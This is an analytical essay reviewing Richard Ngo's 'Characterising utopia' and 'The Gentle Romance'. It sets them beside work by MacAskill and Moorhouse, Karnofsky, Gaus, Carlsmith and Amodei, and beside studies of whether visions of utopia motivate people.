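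Such a worker would have a kind of self-control that Ngo lists among the goods for individuals. He would never procrastinate and would approve of every hour he worked, but somebody else would have chosen his goals. Ngo is unsure whether wireheading is a good way for people to spend their lives, but here an employer would use it as pay.

Ngo is also unsure whether parents should be able to specify their children's characteristics. A child can't agree to its own design. Parents who want their child to get ahead may also choose traits such as height, which give one child an advantage only if other children are shorter.

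### "The Gentle Romance"

The title story of Ngo's collection *The Gentle Romance* takes merging much further than his essay does. At the start, a lonely man begins talking to the AI assistant in his glasses. Later, a brain scanner lets him listen to his own conflicting fears and desires and help them work together. One inspiration Ngo credits is Richard Schwartz, a therapist who treats the mind as a family of separate parts.

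The man makes friends and marries a woman named Elena. They move more and more of their thinking onto computers and eventually give up their bodies. At a second wedding, they join their minds as closely as the two halves of one brain. From then on, Ngo uses the pronoun "ze" for the single person they have become. Ze has three children, who grow up in virtual worlds, and later finds that some old friends have formed a group mind.

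Ze hesitates to join them, because part of zir sees joining as giving in to conformity. But ze decides that ze only ever wanted to be exceptional so that ze could belong somewhere, and ze spends more and more time in the group. By now ze has lost the loneliness and shame that the man felt at the start, and zir children have never had to overcome such feelings.

The couple also lose the key feature of romance, which Ngo describes as deep commitment and trust, with each person knowing that the other is there for them. After the second wedding there is no other person, so their love becomes something closer to self-acceptance, which is valuable but isn't what either of them married for.

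At the end, the group can't agree whether to help settle the stars, so it splits for a while to let each original member decide. The man is alone in his mind for the first time in decades and marvels at how lonely it feels. He chooses at once and is sure that Elena will feel the same. The split gives every member a say, but the decision is whether to go or stay, and the new colonies will be even more tightly joined than his group. His lack of doubt is also weak evidence that merging was good for him, because decades in the group have shaped him and a contented cult member might choose just as quickly.

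Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether the story was hopeful. One saw the man as a puppet who gradually loses the ability to think for himself. Others were horrified when the couple's bodies die in hospital while they hold hands, and one argued that at best a copy of them survives. Ngo compares the couple's minds to the intertwined roots of two trees, but one reader pointed out that trees in real forests choke their neighbours, and wondered which partner had "spiritually died". Another reader defended the ending because the characters have time to reflect before each step and face only mild pressure to take it. *The Gentle Romance Book Review* calls the group mind the "natural conclusion" of one man's growing use of technology.

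Ngo replied that he is a romantic and believes people can gain any amount from such closeness if they are careful and skilful enough. Very few people are today, and he wanted to show AI supplying most of the skill. This is a good answer to the fear that one partner would dominate the other, but not to the fear about survival. If people die with their bodies, no amount of skill would have saved this couple.

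### Could a wonderful future still fall short?

Ngo's open questions may matter more than their place at the end of his essay suggests. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still miss most of the value it could have had. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in that series, he and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia". It has a hundred billion people at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

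MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth half as much as the best one humanity could feasibly reach if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. They call a future a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 90% as much as the best feasible one.

One of the two main premises of their argument is that a future civilisation could make many different moral mistakes without noticing. It might own digital minds as property, or give them votes and let them outnumber humans so heavily that human values disappear. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, the civilisation might also be far too small, since a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one flourishing solar system.

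The other premise is that a single serious mistake can remove most of a future's value. Similarly, someone with good health, money and friends may still have a bad life because of severe depression. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, each varying randomly between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a value of only about 0.07.

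If the goods multiply rather than add up, a catalogue loses one advantage. Readers can no longer reject one of Ngo's entries and keep the rest, because one bad entry can spoil the others. The model doesn't establish that the goods multiply, though, and a reader on the EA Forum objected that it leaves out futures worse than extinction.

The main reply is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "easygoing liberalism", the view that a future is close to ideal if people have plenty and can live as they want. Intuitions about gambles make this view attractive. MacAskill admits that most people would intuitively prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Another EA Forum reader changed the prize to a common-sense utopia twenty times the size. If value is proportional to size, this gamble has twice the expected value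 of the guaranteed utopia. Anyone who still prefers the guaranteed utopia must think that one twenty times larger would be less than ten times as good.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that capping value causes other problems. If good and bad things are capped separately, a tiny share of resources put to bad use can cancel out most of the good. If the cap applies to the good minus the bad, a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one. These problems are real, but it is hard to see why they are worse than ranking a 90% chance of extinction above a hundred billion happy people. MacAskill adds that a gamble can be better in his sense and still be wrong to take.

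Ngo avoids part of the argument about size, since he wants trillions of people and the settlement of other galaxies. His sketch is more vulnerable to objections about what makes a life good, because he doesn't settle the question of wireheading. A civilisation of artists and explorers wastes most of its resources if only pleasant experience matters, but if friendship and achievement matter as well, a civilisation of blissful minds that do nothing may waste even more.

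Ngo's entry on moral progress offers the right kind of remedy. "No Easy Eutopia" argues that humanity is very unlikely to reach a eutopia by accident, so people who worked out what was best and aimed for it might still succeed. But in the next essay of the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that future people are unlikely to home in on that target, and Ngo gives no reason to expect that they will. People might agree on a mistake, know what is right but not care, or be outvoted.

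Ngo's entry on value drift describes the dangers of both fixing our values and letting them change. He is glad that the ancient Greeks, who kept slaves, didn't fix their values for ever, but he also thinks that if values keep changing, the result could look very weird and immoral to us. We couldn't tell from our own shock which changes were bad. Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that a successful future would make us uncomfortable because it was better. In his review of Hanson, Alexander says he thinks people who claim they will accept any future values usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own, and get angry at fiction that imagines worse ones.

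MacAskill prefers to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future without choosing one in advance. Extinction would be very unlikely, many moral views would flourish, and people would reflect carefully before major decisions. Ngo similarly hopes that humanity will be able to set its overall direction. He also wants guardrails that make a long life very hard to ruin beyond repair, but he applies them only to individuals. Guardrails for a whole civilisation would mean delaying irreversible decisions. Settling space, which Ngo looks forward to, may involve such a decision, because the first settlers could take almost all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach.

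## Whether describing utopia helps, and how this essay compares with others

### A small response

*Characterising utopia* drew little discussion, with three comments on the EA Forum and a handful on LessWrong, one of which is Hanson's correction about *The Age of Em*. Only one thread disputes Ngo's account of what makes life good or bad, specifically his claim that pain can be more intense than pleasure. A LessWrong reader agreed about the sense of pain but thought taste works the other way, having never tasted anything even a quarter as bad as beef Wellington is good. That may be right about food, but it doesn't affect Ngo's point, because the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of any meal.

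Another reader called the post "deeply underrated" and asked whether anyone had written a story about a future that would do well by its standards. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter listed the essay among attempts to picture utopia, but grouped it with the "more conceptual" ones. Both had noticed that Ngo offers a way to judge a future but doesn't show anyone living in one. The lack of other criticism is weak evidence that the essay is right, because critics have no single thesis to attack in a list of 78 entries.

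### Does a vision of utopia motivate people?

Ngo's practical reason for writing is that a clearer vision of utopia will probably motivate people to work on the problems preventing it. He gives no evidence for this, but psychologists had already begun to test the idea.

According to the sociologist Ruth Levitas, a utopia can move people to change their society, make them more critical of it, or compensate them for its faults by offering a pleasant escape. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) found that asking people to imagine an ideal society strengthened their intentions to criticise and change their own. The effect seemed to depend on imagining the ideal first and then comparing the present with it. Ngo often reverses this order. In his entry on learning, for example, he first remarks that it is usually a chore today, then suggests that education should be a game.

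The people in that research imagined their own utopias, which they naturally liked, whereas Ngo's readers read about his. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues ran a closer test by giving people a ready-made utopia. They divided 124 people into three groups. One group imagined a green city with clean energy, room for wildlife and just enough for everyone. Another imagined a high-technology city where robots and computers met almost every need and everyone was rich. The third described an ordinary day. Everyone then answered questions about changing society and could give some of a $1 bonus to charity.

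On average, imagining either city didn't make people want to change society more than thinking about an ordinary day did. But among those who imagined the green city, the people who liked it more also wanted change more, and they were more likely to give money to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. There was no such link for the high-technology city. People who liked either city more were also more drawn to utopia as an escape, which fits the warning in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* that utopian thinking can reduce people's engagement with society as well as increase it.

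In a second experiment, with 288 people, the green city increased participants' intentions to do things like sign environmental petitions. Participants were also more likely to think that ordinary people could help bring the green city about, and this belief seemed to account for part of its effect. The researchers suggest that people expect technology to advance whatever they do, and that few of them could help invent it.

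The design of these experiments favored the green city. The main actions in the second one were environmental, and people excited about robots have no special reason to sign a wildlife petition. The researchers also couldn't assign people to like a city, and those who liked the green one may already have been keener on change. Still, the results count against assuming that an attractive picture of the future is enough to make people work for it.

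These results are a problem for Ngo because much of his list for individuals resembles the high-technology city. However, people rated that city as less warm than their own ordinary lives, and his entries on relationships would add warmth. Those entries also give ordinary readers more to do, since most people could invite a lonely neighbour to dinner but hardly anyone can help to cure ageing. AI researchers who read Ngo on LessWrong may feel able to help with the technology too, though nobody has tested whether the essay motivates them.

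Describing utopia could also help by changing what people think is at stake. Karnofsky argues in *Visualizing Utopia* that people who can't believe in a glorious future will put too little effort into preventing the catastrophes that would rule it out. For this purpose, readers have to believe utopia would be good, even if they don't know how to build it.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

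Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has evidence that this is hard to achieve. Some time before Ngo's essay, he collected descriptions of utopia, mostly from fiction, and added some of his own. He then asked several hundred people online to rate the most appealing ones. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), he reported that none averaged as much as 4 on a 5-point scale.

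The winning utopia resembled a proposal in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where people join or leave communities as they like. In Karnofsky's version, people could do anything that didn't interfere with someone else's life, and everyone was wealthy and fulfilled, with strong friendships. Its win surprised him, because most of the respondents were on the political left. A utopia that gave government a central role did terribly. The promise of happiness and friendship probably helped the winner, but a version without it still came third.

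Single properties scored much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all got at least 4.5.

Karnofsky thinks that descriptions of utopia tend to sound "dull, homogeneous and alien". They sound dull because they leave out conflict, which people need for stories, jokes and shared struggles. They sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life has to pick some way of living, and most readers would prefer another. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name, and would miss them in any very different world. His example is a summary of *Walden Two*. Four hours of work a day and plenty of tennis sound like improvements, but he pictures fake smiles and half-hearted players wondering what it is all for.

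A LessWrong commenter explained the dullness by imagining a utopia for cars, a universe full of car washes where soft brushes clean the cars all day, with a few roads that are fun to drive on. This seems a poor use of a universe, even for cars. The commenter argued that people are also machines for doing things, so a world that only looks after them leaves out most of what they are for.

Ngo deals best with homogeneity, since he wants many scales of success and leaves open how far people should share a way of life. He reduces dullness by asking for goals that people must struggle to achieve. He does least about alienness, since someone uneasy about the communal child-rearing in *Walden Two* is unlikely to feel comfortable in a permanently merged mind.

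Avoiding a single picture also has a drawback. Karnofsky observes that a utopia built on abstract choice is hard to imagine and so not very compelling, while a concrete one brings back the other faults. The reader who asked Ngo for a story wanted a concrete picture, which a catalogue can't easily give. Ngo has since written such stories, and "The Gentle Romance" divided its readers much as Karnofsky would predict.

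Single properties scored higher in the survey than complete societies, which seems to favour a catalogue over a blueprint. But complete societies might score lower even if nothing is wrong with describing a utopia in full, because they have more features to dislike. Suppose each feature puts off 10% of people, independently of the others. Only about 35% of people would then like everything about a society with ten features, and fewer than one in a thousand would like all 68 of the improvements in the first three parts of Ngo's essay. A catalogue is therefore easier to like than a blueprint only if readers can treat its entries as optional. The three properties that Karnofsky reports as scoring so well are also all absences of something bad. Their scores suggest that people would welcome Ngo's entries on poverty and war, but not that they would welcome brain interfaces.

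Karnofsky's own solution is a range of utopias. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, and the most radical is a world where everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. In between is a world where nobody needs to work for food or medicine and art is far more ambitious. A "song" might let its audience live through fifty years of someone's life, including a marriage and a painful divorce, so that they hear one piece of music at exactly the right moment. He also imagines a waiting room with doors to several such worlds, where each person would choose a door and a rule for reconsidering the choice.

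Ngo sorts changes by whether it is clear which direction is better, so he counts uploading as an improvement but treats privacy, a much more familiar subject, as contentious. This is more useful than Karnofsky's arrangement for deciding what to work towards, but only if Ngo's confidence about the radical changes is justified. Karnofsky's is more useful for seeing how much of present life a change would disturb.

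### Do the separate improvements fit together?

An EA Forum reader raised a deeper objection, taken from *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) by the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. In this argument, every possible society is a point in a landscape, with better societies higher up. Laws and customs interact, so two very similar societies can differ greatly in value, and the landscape is full of separate peaks and sudden drops. A society that aims for a distant peak will probably miss it slightly, and a slight miss could be a disaster. The reader didn't fully accept the argument, but took its lesson to be that we should just keep making local improvements.

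Another reader found this baffling. If the best societies are probably far from the nearest peak, that is a reason to search more widely.

Suppose a society has a value of 50. If people stop ageing and nothing else changes, its value falls to 40, because rulers no longer die of old age. If it instead sets strict limits on how long anyone can hold power while lives remain short, its value falls to 45, because leaders have to leave just as they become experienced enough to be useful. If it does both, its value rises to 80. People who make one change at a time, and only when that change is an improvement, will stay at 50. They can discover the better society only by thinking about a combination they have never tried.

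But they also have to be right about the 80. Gaus thinks that people can understand and evaluate only arrangements close to their own, so the heights of distant peaks are mostly guesswork. The reply is therefore a good argument for thinking about distant societies but a much weaker one for moving towards them. People could learn more if different communities tried different arrangements while others watched. Gaus recommends something fairly close to this, which Neufeld and Watson, in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, describe as an "Open Society" that gives up any collective ideal of justice. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, objects that the landscape metaphor obscures the question of how anyone justifies an ideal in the first place, and that the Open Society looks a lot like the ideals Gaus wants to reject.

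Writing a catalogue lets Ngo avoid aiming at one exact society, but it doesn't escape the objection. His 68 improvements form 2,278 pairs, and he discusses the interactions in only a few. For example, he admits that the ethics of a world without death are complicated, but this hardly affects what he writes about politics. These gaps matter little if most of the improvements add their value independently, as cures for different diseases usually do. But extreme longevity and direct links between minds would change almost everything else on the list.

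Karnofsky also expects people to improve the world in small steps, but he is more optimistic about the results. Many people now treat sex almost as casually as the characters in Huxley's dystopia *Brave New World* do, but people who want to be monogamous still can be, and he thinks the change has been good overall. A change can sound terrible when we imagine everyone making it at once, yet turn out well when only some people adopt it. Small steps work less well when one person's choice alters everyone else's situation, as it would if a few families had enough children to crowd out the rest.

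### Other visions of a good future

A LessWrong user proposed UtopiaBench, a ranking of positive visions by how specific and plausible they are and how good a world they describe. Karnofsky's survey suggests that being specific makes the other two criteria harder to meet, since added details give readers more to dislike and more to doubt.

The first criterion is hard to apply because people disagree about what is good. One commenter on the proposal argued that if engineers could rewrite the brain's reward circuits, designing varied lives would be pointless, since people value variety only because of their existing circuits. On this view, the best future would be constant bliss for almost everyone. But explaining where a value came from doesn't show that it is mistaken. Parents love their children because of how evolution shaped their brains, and few would think this a reason to have the love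 removed.

*Actually possible* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides utopias into concrete and sublime ones. Concrete utopias often look like slightly altered versions of the present, so they understate how much better life could be. Sublime ones present a perfect future as beyond our understanding, which makes them less naive but can leave them without substance or emotional appeal. Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments of life and imagining continuing in the same direction. He thinks the best future differs from a repaired version of today's world in the way being awake differs from being asleep.

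Ngo describes both concrete features of utopia, such as local votes and sports, and sublime ones, such as states of consciousness that nobody can now conceive of. He also extrapolates from peak experiences, as Carlsmith did a year later, when he imagines the ecstasy of someone's best day becoming their ordinary mood. This method works better for experiences than for institutions. Most people can remember a moment of great love or joy, but nobody has had a comparable experience of accountable government from which to work out what a perfect one would be like.

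*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is much more definite. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, which could defeat most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also covers mental health, poverty, democracy and work. He avoids the science-fiction tone that Ngo embraces, which makes his future easier to believe in. He agrees with Ngo that meaning comes mostly from relationships, but he mentions this only in passing and doesn't describe how relationships could improve.

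When UtopiaBench was announced, Amodei's essay ranked first, although UtopiaBench's creator didn't think the essay was a great vision of utopia. One commenter complained that the essay makes claims about different aspects of life in isolation and never depicts a coherent future. Ngo's essay deliberately takes the same approach.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 EA Forum post, groups visions of life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people at most mental work. One group relies on abundance to make cooperation more rewarding than conflict. Others protect each group's freedom to leave, keep options open while humanity reflects, divide the universe between humans and AIs, or have AI work out what people would want. The post also distinguishes visions of a destination from visions of a "generator", a process that should lead to a good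 future without anyone having to specify it in advance. Most of Ngo's entries describe destinations. His hopes for moral progress and better coordination are closer to generators, and they are safer if he is wrong about the rest.

| Vision | What would be good | How specific | Route from the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterising utopia* | Many goods, with a whole part on relationships | Many features, but nobody's daily life | Almost none |
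| Carlsmith | Lives far better than today's best moments | Low, since the best future is hard to grasp | Almost none |
| Amodei | Health, prosperity, democracy | High for medicine, lower for meaning | Partial, mainly in politics |
| Clusters in *Mapping Positive Visions* | Cooperation, freedom or time to reflect | Higher for institutions than for lives | Mostly missing |

Ngo's essay is the broadest of these about what makes a life good, and its attention to status is a strength that the mapping makes easier to see. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* criticises the popular hope that AI will cure cancer, solve energy and leave everything else alone, partly because people would still compete over rank. Ngo had given that subject its own heading in 2020. His view of status is also a problem for the first cluster, which assumes that people care more about what they have than about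 how they rank. If he is right, people might keep fighting over their shares even if there were much more to go around.

### The missing route

The most serious criticism of all these visions, made in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, is that they "lack a theory of transition". They describe where humanity ends up but skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly, institutions for cooperation are incomplete and power is still contested. Even if abundance would eventually make people peaceful, the expectation of it might cause a last scramble for position beforehand.

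In the comments on UtopiaBench, one reader wanted to exclude Amodei's essay because it doesn't explain how people solve the hard problems. The reader argued that a valid entry must at least try to explain how to align AI (make it reliably do what people intend) and how to prevent extreme concentrations of power. Attaching dates to events would help expose gaps, since a story that jumps to universal happiness in 2035 has obviously left something out. Amodei does offer part of a route, and much more of one than Ngo does. In it, a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI and shares the benefits with countries that join.

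Another reader strongly disagreed with the proposed rule. This reader argued that if a vision shows convincingly that one plausible future is better than another, people can use that knowledge in their plans, and that it is fine to have ambitions they can't yet carry out. The same reader thought "cure cancer" fails even this test, because a future in which people do well in other ways but neglect to cure cancer is too implausible to be worth comparing.

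By that standard, Ngo's entries on health are among his least useful, no matter how many people would agree with them. His entry on self-control is more useful, because an AI assistant could either help people follow the desires they endorse on reflection or give them whatever they want at the moment, and companies can build either kind. His entries on friendship are useful even without a theory of the transition to AGI, because people can start teaching children how to be good friends now.

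For the larger changes, the reply is only partly right, because how people reach a future can affect how good it is. Imagine two futures in which machines make everybody rich. In one, a single company owns the machines and gives the proceeds away. In the other, ownership is so widely spread that nobody could cut off anyone else. Ngo's entry on wealth fits both equally well, and people might live in the same comfort in each until the company stopped giving the proceeds away. He asks for accountable government, which is a reason to prefer the second, but people may settle who owns the machines long before they have the kind of government he hopes for.
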